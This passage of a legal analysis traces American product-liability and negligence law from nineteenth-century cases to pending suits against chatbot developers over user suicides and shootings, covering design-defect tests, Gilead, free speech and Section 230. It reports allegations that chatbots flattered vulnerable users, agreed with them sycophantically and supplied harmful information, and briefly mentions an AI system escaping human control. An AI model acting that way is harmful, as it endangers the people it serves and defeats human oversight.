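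Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote the idea as a rule that other courts could use. The Institute publishes "Restatements", which set out the common law in numbered sections and have no legal force until a court adopts them. Section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) covers anyone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", as the California Court of Appeal quotes it in *Shepard v. Superior Court*. The seller is liable for physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care. Courts in most states adopted the section or something close to it.

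The drafters took no position on whether strict liability protected bystanders, noting that no court had yet applied it in favour of someone who was neither a user nor a consumer.

In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended product liability to bystanders. Sandra Elmore's Rambler station wagon had covered fewer than 2,800 miles when, on her evidence, its drive shaft came loose and dug into the road. The car swerved across the highway and hit one driven by Anna Waters, who had never bought or used a Rambler. The trial judge ended both women's cases before they reached the jury, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The justices reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, while bystanders can do neither. If the law treats the two groups differently, they said, bystanders should get more protection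 than users where injury to bystanders is reasonably foreseeable. The court acknowledged in a later opinion that *Elmore* covered a group that the Restatement did not.

### What the scholars contributed

The law changed faster after 1960. Courts took 64 years to get from *Thomas* to *MacPherson*, but nine to get from *Henningsen* to *Elmore*. Levi's account fits the earlier, slower period better.

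In *The Invention of Enterprise Liability* (1985), the Yale law professor George Priest offered a different explanation for the change in product liability law in the 1960s. He traced it to a theory that academics had developed over the previous decades. The theory held that a business should pay for the injuries its activities cause, even if it is not at fault, because it is better placed to prevent them or insure against them. Fleming James had argued for spreading losses, Friedrich Kessler had attacked standard-form contracts, and William Prosser put the arguments into a form courts could use. Priest argued that judges changed the law because they adopted these ideas, not because products had suddenly become more dangerous.

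The opinions give him some support. Traynor's concurrence cites many law-review articles. In *Greenman* he did not repeat the reasons for strict liability but referred readers to Prosser and to the treatise by James and Fowler Harper. *Elmore* quotes the same treatise's description of the exclusion of bystanders as "the distorted shadow of a vanishing privity". Prosser was also the reporter, or lead drafter, of the Second Restatement, so a scholar who had argued for the rule wrote its official summary. Geistfeld (2003), in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, also connects Traynor's reasoning to enterprise liability and credits the theory to the Legal Realists, scholars who wanted judges to consider the practical effects of rules.

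Priest's account can be taken too far, because Traynor stated nearly the whole theory in 1944 and it had little effect for sixteen years. By the time he won, he could cite more than a dozen decisions that supported it. It seems more likely that scholars supplied a reason to generalise and that the accumulated injuries gave judges enough confidence to accept it. For AI, the two accounts differ mainly in timing. A general duty might take decades of cases under Levi's account, but under Priest's, a few receptive courts could establish one within a few years if the theory were ready in advance.

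### Where the expansion stopped

Strict liability never covered every kind of loss. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), the California Supreme Court declined to apply it to purely financial loss, reasoning that it was designed for "the distinct problem of physical injuries". It did not cover services either. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026) gives the usual justification that a customer normally deals directly with a service provider, and so has a contract and a better chance of proving negligence.

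The biggest retreat concerned design. A jury could see what was wrong with MacPherson's wheel because it was plainly worse than others of its kind, but a bad design is the same in every unit, so there is no better unit to compare it with. The test associated with section 402A was whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In 1998 the Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability dropped that test for design defects and generally required the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. A jury applying that standard weighs precautions against dangers, much as it would in a negligence case. Mark Geistfeld, writing for The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the change to a widespread assumption that section 402A was written for manufacturing defects, which made the consumer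 test look redundant.

The retreat from strict liability was limited. Greenman's experts had testified about better ways of fastening the machine, so he would probably have met the later requirement to show a safer alternative design. The Raines might meet it too, by pointing to OpenAI's earlier rule of refusing to discuss self-harm. California has also kept the consumer-expectations test alongside the risk-benefit test since *Barker v. Lull*. But claims about a chatbot's behaviour are design claims, and strict liability has weakened most for those.

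English law went further than American law towards a general duty, and then backed away. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which the House of Lords decided on appeal from Scotland, concerned a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. Lord Macmillan drew on *Thomas* and *MacPherson*. Lord Atkin read *Winterbottom* narrowly, as a case in which the coachman had alleged only a breach of contract, and proposed a duty of reasonable care towards anyone whom a person ought to foresee injuring. In the 1970s English judges came close to treating that as a universal test. They had abandoned this by the early 1990s, and although they still quote Lord Atkin's principle, they now prefer to extend duties in small steps from decided cases.

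### How well AI fits the pattern

Plaintiffs suing AI companies start from a better position than the coachman did, because California and Florida already impose a duty by default. The sorting that Levi described would therefore be reversed, with developers asking for exceptions. A single appellate ruling could quickly confirm the duty for chatbots generally or remove a whole class of victims from it, as *Kuciemba* did.

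The suicide suits are accumulating much as the bottle and scaffold cases did, with similar injuries, named victims and a small number of defendants. Traynor's reasons also apply fairly well to chatbots, because users can't inspect a language model and its developer is far better placed to notice and fix a recurring danger.

Catastrophic misuse of AI would not produce that sort of series. A judge faced with the first AI-assisted mass-casualty attack would have no similar earlier cases, as there were with the scaffold and the urn, only rulings about suicides and perhaps shootings. Cardozo also required a danger "not merely possible, but probable", while many warnings about catastrophic AI concern events that would be terrible but are unlikely in any given year. This is an obstacle but not a bar, because modern negligence law lets a jury weigh the size of a harm against its likelihood. The Versailles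 example helps plaintiffs somewhat. In 1842 the contractor's lawyer argued that it would be absurd to let every victim of a train accident sue the maker of the axle, but such suits are ordinary under *Elmore*. That does not settle whether courts would accept far more plaintiffs than one train accident could produce.

The cause of the injury also differs. In all the leading American cases a thing broke, exploded or poisoned someone, and no other person chose the harm. Cardozo stressed that there was "no break in the chain of cause and effect". A chatbot's words lead to injury through a decision made by the victim or by a user who attacks them. So *Elmore* helps the family of a shooting victim less than its language about bystanders suggests. Its facts are closer to those of an AI system escaping human control, because the Rambler crossed the road against its driver's wishes and no criminal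 was involved. But American Motors had sold the car, and a developer may never have sold the system that escapes.

Cardozo also declined to decide whether component makers owe the final user a duty of care. The same court held a component maker liable in *Smith v. Peerless Glass Co.* (1932). A company that supplies a model for other firms to build into their apps is in roughly the wheel maker's position, and can expect plaintiffs to rely on *Smith*.

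Appellate rulings are so far the weakest part of AI law. The American decisions that widened liability came after witnesses had testified, often because the manufacturer appealed. Winchester, Buick, the Coca-Cola bottler and Yuba Power Products all lost before juries and appealed, and the rulings against them became precedents for their whole industries. *Winterbottom*, which narrowed liability, was decided on the pleadings, before any testimony. A chatbot company that loses before a jury could settle instead of appealing, which would avoid an appellate precedent.

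If courts do generalise, they may do so through negligence rather than strict liability. According to SCOCAblog, a California judge in the social media addiction litigation ruled that platforms are services and described product law as "created in a different era to solve different problems". She thought negligence was better suited to new technology. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. SCOCAblog criticises the ruling, arguing that courts built product law precisely to keep up with technological change. But the judge's approach helps those who want a wide duty, because negligence doesn't require a product, a sale or a user.

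### The Institute's project on AI

The American Law Institute began work on AI in October 2024 with Geistfeld as its reporter, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale has since joined him. They are writing *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* instead of a Restatement because, as Geistfeld said at the launch, there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated". Principles are recommendations based on existing law. A court can adopt them as it would a persuasive article, but they are less reliable than a Restatement as a description of what courts already do. As of November 2026, the project was still under way, and only members and participants could read the drafts. The Institute had scheduled an advisers' meeting for 30 October on a preliminary draft, which is an early stage. The Institute's Council and members must approve a text before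 it becomes the Institute's position.

The advisers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with plaintiffs' lawyers, academics and judges. One of the judges, Carolyn Kuhl, made the ruling on social media platforms. That mix makes an abrupt change unlikely, though advisers comment on drafts rather than write them.

The project is limited for now to bodily injury and property damage. It would cover a suicide or a mass-casualty attack, but not purely financial losses caused by a system outside its developer's control. The California Supreme Court drew the same line in *Seely*.

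The two reporters' separate publications suggest that they will not simply repeat the 1960s. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main legal basis for governing how companies develop and release foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which chatbots run. Because he includes development, his approach could reach conduct that strict product liability does not. In a post that The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to June, Geistfeld disputes the claim that strict liability for commercial AI would be efficient. He argues that wider liability would make compensating victims through insurance substantially more expensive. Traynor assumed that manufacturers could insure and pass on the cost. If Geistfeld is right, that assumption is weaker for AI than it was for bottles.

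A cautious text from the Institute might not hold courts back. Section 402A expressly left open whether it protected bystanders, and four years later the California Supreme Court extended it to them in *Elmore*. But the court could cite decisions from Michigan and Connecticut that had already done so.

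## Is a chatbot a product, and what would make its design defective?

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. The older cases involved objects that customers took home, such as cars, bottles and power tools, whereas ChatGPT runs on its developer's computers and gives different responses to every user. Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, and finds it unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. Whether a chatbot is a product also matters for negligence claims, at least in California, where the state's highest court doubts that a manufacturer can be negligent over a product with no defect.

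### A mushroom guide and an airport chart

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not hold the book's American publisher strictly liable, because the printed book is a product but the ideas in it are not. The judges reasoned that authors might keep useful ideas to themselves if they had to pay for every mistake regardless of fault. The readers' negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it sells.

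The readers in *Winter* relied on cases about charts that guide pilots into airports. In one, *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The chart's figures were correct, but its two diagrams looked as if they shared a scale, when one covered three miles from the airport and the other fifteen. The court treated the chart as a defective product. The *Winter* judges said such charts were technical tools, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use one. They added in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

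People use chatbots in both ways. Someone who follows a chatbot's schedule for stopping epilepsy medicine, as Bowen Wan allegedly did, relies on it much as a pilot relies on a chart. Someone who discusses Stoic philosophy with it is more like a person reading a book. Chatbot developers also have a weaker claim than Putnam to a publisher's defense, because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas OpenAI trained the system that composed the answers.

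Later judges applied the same distinction to entertainment. After a school shooting in Kentucky, victims' parents sued the makers of video games, films and websites that they blamed for influencing the gunman. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in those works were not products.

### The app and the ideas it expresses

Judge Conway had little legal guidance when she applied this distinction to Character.AI in *Garcia*. Section 402A of the Restatement, which Florida follows, gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. She relied on a Florida trial judge's 2022 ruling in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver who had allegedly been looking at the Lyft app. That judge had called the app a product because the claim concerned a fault in the app, not any idea in it. Conway also cited a recommendation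 against the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended that case before any judge adopted the recommendation.

She then sorted Garcia's complaints, treating the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms as features of the app, and what the characters said about sex and suicide as content. But Conway weakened this distinction by adding that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". A developer could object that every harmful answer is possible only because of how someone designed the system, which would leave almost nothing to classify as content.

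The line between design and content is hard to draw for language models because their developers shape the words themselves, through training and written rules. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases attack what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". A tendency to agree with users is a property of the system that engineers can measure across thousands of conversations, but it shows up only in what the chatbot writes. A workable test might be whether a jury could find the defect without deciding that any particular sentence was wrong. A claim about missing age checks would pass easily, as would a claim that the system failed to interrupt a conversation after the company's own software had flagged it. A claim about excessive agreement would pass if the evidence concerned a pattern, but probably not if it concerned one bad reply.

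Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes *Garcia* as part of a wider trend. In that ruling, Conway let Garcia sue Google as a component maker as well, because Google had allegedly contributed technology to the model and supplied computing without which the product would not have existed. Publishing research that someone else later used would not have been enough. A company that adapts its model for another firm's app therefore faces more legal risk under her reasoning than one that only publishes a paper.

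OpenAI argues in California that ChatGPT is a service and in Florida that it is not a product. Google's argument in a California suit by a father over his son's suicide looks narrower. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's position that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability. Families could still bring product claims over missing age checks if a court accepted only Google's argument, but not if it accepted OpenAI's.

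The service argument has some force because OpenAI can change ChatGPT overnight for everyone, which makes its relationship with users look more like a continuing service than a sale. But ChatGPT's users don't get the individual attention or the chance to negotiate terms that an accountant's or engineer's clients get, so they are closer to the buyers Traynor had in mind.

### What the social media cases add

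Within about a month of each other in late 2023, two California judges classified the same social media platforms differently. In October, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product claims in the state cases but kept the negligence claims. She reasoned that product law belonged to a different era, that a platform is not a tangible object, and that each user's experience of it is different. Her last reason applies even more strongly to a chatbot.

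In November Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling the federal cases, refused to decide whether a whole platform was a product. Instead, she asked whether each alleged defect resembled a feature of an ordinary object. Parental controls did, because medicine bottles have child-resistant caps and televisions let parents block channels. Her approach suits chatbots better than a single answer for the whole chatbot would. Age checks, memory, usage limits and crisis alerts all have fairly close physical or commercial equivalents, and a judge could exclude the chatbot's opinions from the analysis.

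Kuhl's approach got a case to a jury. In the March 2026 trial, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded her millions of dollars. On 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of content. Meta expects to win on appeal, mainly on statutory and constitutional grounds. The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* shows the parties preparing for another round in September.

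But the verdict concerned one user, and California judges have been less receptive to plaintiffs who were not users. In November 2026, a state appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The jury's verdict is therefore more encouraging for a family suing over a chatbot than for a school, an employer or a city.

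Establishing that a chatbot is a product would not help every plaintiff. Mondaq cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company because the state's product law requires a physical injury. Users who say a chatbot made them psychotic could face the same objection there. Financial losses are even harder to recover. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026 after a woman who had settled a disability claim allegedly turned to ChatGPT, fired her lawyer and filed dozens of pointless motions. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is a product liability case because the failure lay in the chatbot's design. Even if it is, California does not apply strict liability to purely financial losses.

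The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or through the cloud. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Any individual injured by a defective product can claim, not only its user, and the injuries include medically recognised damage to mental health. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. But the directive keeps a version of the *Winter* distinction. Under its recitals, information is not a product, so European judges will still have to separate a chatbot's design from what it says. American courts need not defer to the directive, but it weakens the claim that product liability cannot work for software.

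### Two ways to prove a bad design

Once a court accepts that some part of a chatbot is a product, a family must show that its design was defective. California's tests come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site when its load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber struck him. He argued that the machine should have had safety features such as stabilising arms and a protective roof.

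The court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove that a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. For this second test, the family only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In her concurrence in the California Supreme Court's *Gilead* decision, Chief Justice Guerrero listed the main considerations in weighing them as the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer design, the cost of that design, and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

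California courts reserve the consumer test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Most claims about how engineers trained a model will probably fall outside it, but some allegations fit it well. McGuireWoods summarises a claim that ChatGPT showed Zane Shamblin a message saying it was handing him over to a human, but did not connect him to anyone. If that happened, jurors would not need an expert to tell them what users expect from such a message.

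### Ending the conversation, with numbers

Suppose the family says the chatbot should have ended the conversation at signs of self-harm. The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real system. A chatbot has 10 million users in a month, of whom 10,000 are at serious risk. If it keeps talking to them, 120 of the 10,000 will die by suicide. Ending the conversation saves a third of the users cut off who would otherwise have died, but it also causes the death of one in every 500 at-risk users cut off, because they had nobody else to talk to.

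The developer can set its detector in two ways. If the detector acts on weak signs, it catches three-quarters of the users at risk and wrongly cuts off 1 percent of everyone else. If it waits for strong signs, it catches half of the users at risk and wrongly cuts off 0.01 percent of everyone else.

| Illustrative monthly result | Acts on weak signs | Acts on strong signs |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users cut off | 7,500 | 5,000 |
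| Other users cut off by mistake | 99,900 | 999 |
| Deaths prevented | 30 | 20 |
| Deaths caused by the cut-off | 15 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 15 | 10 |

OpenAI could object that acting on weak signs interrupts almost 100,000 novelists, nurses, students and people worried about a friend. A jury would probably give these false alarms little weight against 15 lives, and a developer that found them intolerable could choose the stricter setting and still save ten.

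The stronger objection is that cutting people off may harm those who need help. If it kills one at-risk user in 250 instead of one in 500, neither setting saves lives on balance. That rate is hard to measure because a company can hardly run a trial that randomly cuts off suicidal people, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Under strict liability, the burden shifts to the company once the family has shown causation, and missing data counts against the company. In negligence, the burden stays with the family, so missing data helps the company.

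Families can also propose a gentler design than one that ends the conversation. The chatbot could refuse to discuss methods, stop agreeing that death is a solution, and bring in a real person while staying available. If this design saved the same 30 people and caused only five deaths, it would save 25 on balance, and the company's objection to a hard cut-off would no longer help it much. The company would have to pay staff to respond, and a jury would weigh that cost against the company's resources and the number of users involved.

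The Raines and the Wans cite ChatGPT's firm refusal to print copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, to prove that a safer design was feasible. The comparison is good evidence that refusal is technically possible and inexpensive, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT can detect when a user is at risk. A request for lyrics is usually obvious, while a person in despair may talk about tiredness or a character in a story. However, the Raines allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages.

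The comparison with copyright refusals ignores the drawbacks of refusing. Mistakenly refusing a lonely person could do much more harm than mistakenly withholding a verse. The comparison may still affect a jury deciding whether OpenAI was careless, because it suggests that the company took more trouble over publishers' rights than over its users' safety. Under the risk-benefit test it should not matter, since jurors are judging the design and not the company's priorities.

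### If the company had something safer

The *Gilead* litigation tested whether a manufacturer can be negligent even if its product has no defect. About 23,000 cases depended on the answer, according to Mondaq's *No Defect, No Duty*. Gilead began selling the HIV drug TDF in 2001 while studying a related drug, TAF, which the plaintiffs say caused less damage to kidneys and bones. It compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 patients. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its TDF patent expired. The plaintiffs alleged that it had delayed TAF deliberately to maximize profits from both drugs. Gilead said the trial had not shown that TAF was better.

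On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled 6–1 for Gilead. The majority thought a company could not know from such a small trial that a drug was safer. It was also concerned about cost, since Gilead had estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million. It warned that if Gilead lost, a carmaker could be sued for not introducing automatic braking sooner, even if its cars were not defective.

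The majority doubted that such a duty exists but did not rule it out, and the two concurring opinions are even less favourable to plaintiffs. Chief Justice Guerrero would have held that every negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product requires a defect. Justice Kruger, writing for herself and two others who had joined the majority, shared the Chief Justice's scepticism and stressed that the majority had assumed a wider duty only for the sake of argument. Six of the seven judges, one of them sitting temporarily, therefore signed opinions expressing doubt about the duty.

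Defence lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Mondaq calls it strong precedent for manufacturers in every industry. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* says the reasoning depends heavily on the fact that the alternative drug had not finished large-scale testing or won approval. This second reading is closer to the majority's holding and leaves more room for claims against AI developers. A new refusal rule needs no regulatory approval or prescription, and a developer can test a safeguard on millions of recorded conversations and switch it on for everyone in a day. The Raines' proposed alternative differs even more from TAF, because OpenAI had already used it.

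A family suing over a chatbot can also avoid *Gilead* by alleging a defect. It would argue that a safeguard the developer had but did not use proves that a safer design was feasible, so the version on sale is defective. That argument works for a tested safeguard that the company could have added cheaply, but not for a research idea that might have made models safer had the company funded it. *Gilead* probably rules out such a claim in California.

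The decision also makes it riskier for OpenAI to argue that its chatbot is a service, because plaintiffs may not have to prove a defect if the company is not a manufacturer. OpenAI can plead in the alternative that the chatbot is a product without a defect, but a judge who accepted the service label could follow Kuhl and let a jury consider the company's conduct as a whole.

### Refusal, monitoring and staged release

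AI systems may also have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Three precautions that are at issue in the suicide suits, or similar to ones that are, could also apply to these capabilities.

Refusal is the safeguard that carries over most easily from suicide cases to other dangers. A jury deciding whether a chatbot was defective because it explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen would weigh the same considerations as one deciding whether a chatbot was defective because it gave a teenager suicide methods. The danger is far graver, the mechanism is the same, and the drawbacks are smaller, because refusing does not abandon a person in crisis. Legitimate researchers would lose some help, but a developer could verify who they are and give them separate access. The low likelihood of harm favours the developer, since such attacks are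 rare and the attacker might have found the information elsewhere.

Arguments about monitoring are harder to extend from suicides to attacks on other people. In the suicide cases, the warning signs accumulate over weeks in one person's account, and the Raines say that the company's software detected them. Someone planning an attack has a reason to hide and can spread harmless-looking questions over several accounts. Product law also suits monitoring poorly, because a jury usually judges a design as it was when the product reached the customer, and monitoring continues after release. Negligence law suits it better. If courts hold that a company must act when its own systems flag a user as suicidal, a plaintiff could argue that it must also act when they flag a user as planning a massacre. That duty would be narrower than a duty to search for every possible attacker.

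Staged release means giving a system to a few vetted users first and widening access as evidence of its safety grows. Families suing over suicides come close to arguing for this when they accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to the public, but a rushed launch is not itself a defect. They have to show that the product was unsafe, and the rush helps explain why it was.

In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court considered whether a product should have been sold to the general public at all. Victims of a mass shooting in a San Francisco office tower argued that a gunmaker had been negligent in selling a semi-automatic pistol to ordinary buyers. The court treated this as a risk-benefit claim under another name and rejected it because a state statute barred such claims against gunmakers. The statute applied only to gunmakers, and the legislature repealed it the following year. A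 plaintiff could adapt the victims' argument to an AI developer, claiming that the risks of open access outweighed its benefits and that a version for vetted users was the safer alternative. The claim would still require a release, because a developer that kept the system for its own use would not have put a product on the market.

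## Do free-speech law and Section 230 block these claims?

By early December 2026, the press had reported no case of either defence defeating a suit over a chatbot user's death, and no appeal court had ruled on the question. The First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging free speech, is the greater threat to the families' claims because it overrides negligence law as well as product law. Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, is harder to apply to chatbots because the developer's own system generates most of the words.

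### Is the output speech, and whose?

The First Amendment restrains governments, and the US Supreme Court held in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, that this includes courts awarding damages for speech in private lawsuits. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* starts from that rule and warns that developers facing broad liability will restrict what chatbots tell everyone, beginning with the practical advice that users value most.

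The company must next show that the output is speech. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company can either claim the words as its own expression or rely on its users' right to receive them. Character.AI relied on its users' right in *Garcia*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* recounts that the company also cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful media, including some over a minor's suicide.

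Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court, Middle District of Florida, 2025) is narrower than many summaries suggest. She held that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of young male customers. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. But she did not rule that the output wasn't speech, and the company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence.

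Conway objected that the defendants had relied on analogies. Video games qualify as speech because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, but the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett had asked whether a company makes any expressive choice of its own when it leaves a language model to decide which posts are "hateful." Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation.

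FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's approach unduly narrow and her use of Barrett's opinion misplaced. AEI also thinks Conway's reasoning was wrong, and warns that a final ruling along those lines would deter companies from developing generative AI. The critics' argument is stronger on this point. Barrett was asking about software that removes other people's posts, and she left the question open. And if the right belongs to the users, as Conway had just accepted, it should matter less whether a human chose each sentence. But Conway refused to certify the issue for an early appeal in July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026), and the settlement ended the matter.

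Appeals courts will probably treat most chatbot conversation as speech, since people read it for its ideas, as they do a book. That would not end the families' suits. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, points out that some speech has no constitutional protection and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to die by suicide. But in 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting it, including assistance given through words.

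### From Hustler to the murder manual

The usual test for dangerous speech comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. A developer that carelessly lets its chatbot say something harmful has not directed the speech to inciting anyone, so a family that had to meet this test would nearly always lose.

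*Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) shows how hard the test is for parents to meet. A 14-year-old boy died imitating a dangerous practice described in *Hustler*, which had told readers not to try it. A jury awarded his mother damages, but a federal appeals court reversed because the article did not incite him. The court also said that negligence alone could not support liability for incitement.

Ten years later, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court let a case against a publisher go forward. A hired killer had murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, the publisher, for aiding and abetting murder. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped this killer. The court held that the First Amendment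 did not protect such deliberate help, and Paladin settled before trial.

Plaintiffs in the AI suits can cite *Rice* for the principle that instructions may be assistance and not merely advocacy. The case is much less useful for a negligence claim. The judges cautioned that the First Amendment might bar liability based only on knowing or foreseeing that someone could misuse information, and negligence plaintiffs normally rely on foreseeability. AI developers are also unlikely to concede that they meant to help a murderer.

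A California precedent suits the families better. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station and dismissed its free-speech defence in a few lines. It did not require the plaintiffs to meet the Brandenburg test or prove intent.

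California's Court of Appeal read *Weirum* narrowly in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), where parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide. The court reasoned that the radio station in *Weirum* had urged listeners on in real time, while Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier for the general public. A chatbot, like the station, communicates in real time, and it is arguably more direct because it answers one person and adjusts to what that person has just said. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI's software flagged Adam's messages, they can also argue that the company had information about him that no magazine has about a reader.

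In the shooting cases, the same distinction helps the company more. OpenAI's spokesman said ChatGPT gave the Florida State University gunman "factual responses" that he could have found in public sources, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. The company has also made this point in court. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield it, according to Capriel (2026), *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the evidence shows only neutral answers to factual questions, her case will look much like *Winter*, the mushroom-guide case. But her side also alleges that the chatbot flattered the gunman and failed to connect his questions about suicide, terrorism and mass shootings, allegations that would not apply to an encyclopedia.

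### Section 230 and text the company writes itself

Under Section 230, an online service provider may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A company using this defence generally has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher, and that the information came from another source. A person or company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as a source.

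The last condition is the hardest for a chatbot company to meet. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, says Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. Semafor quotes Sam Altman telling the Senate in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework", but OpenAI can still use it as a defence.

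Defendants can reply that a model recombines text that other people wrote, so its output is third-party information in a new order. They can also argue that the user's prompt produces the answer. The second argument has some merit for Character.AI, whose users can write their own characters, although according to Conway's summary of the allegations, those characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

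A federal court considered the prompt argument in March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had allegedly used Meta's AI tools to write advertisements for an investment fraud. The judge accepted that the tools would not have produced the false statements without the scammers' input, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". The case later failed because federal securities law preempted the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that on one reading of the ruling, Section 230 covers only output that a model copies word for word from a source or the user.

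On that reading, a company might have the defence when its chatbot reproduces a web page, but not when the chatbot explains the same facts in its own words. OpenAI's point that the gunman could have found the information elsewhere therefore does little to support a Section 230 defence, because the protection depends on who provided the information, not on whether others could have.

The two defences also conflict, because a company that claims chatbot output as its own expression can hardly say that the output came from someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore fell outside Section 230. OpenAI can partly avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information. It has also treated the user as the author. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) reports that, in a defamation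 suit in Georgia, the company called ChatGPT a private drafting tool for content that the user owns. That description would suit a Section 230 defence better than a free-speech one, but it is hard to apply to someone who asked the chatbot for advice.

### Suing over the design

Families can avoid most of this argument by suing over design. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a crash that killed three young men in a speeding car. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and their parents alleged that many users believed the app rewarded anyone who passed 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and Snap could have made it safer without changing anything its users posted.

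But in 2025 the same court rejected design claims by a man who had met adults through the dating app Grindr when he was 15, because the proposed duty would have required the company to police its users' communications. This obstacle is smaller for chatbots, since the developer produces the messages a plaintiff would want it to control.

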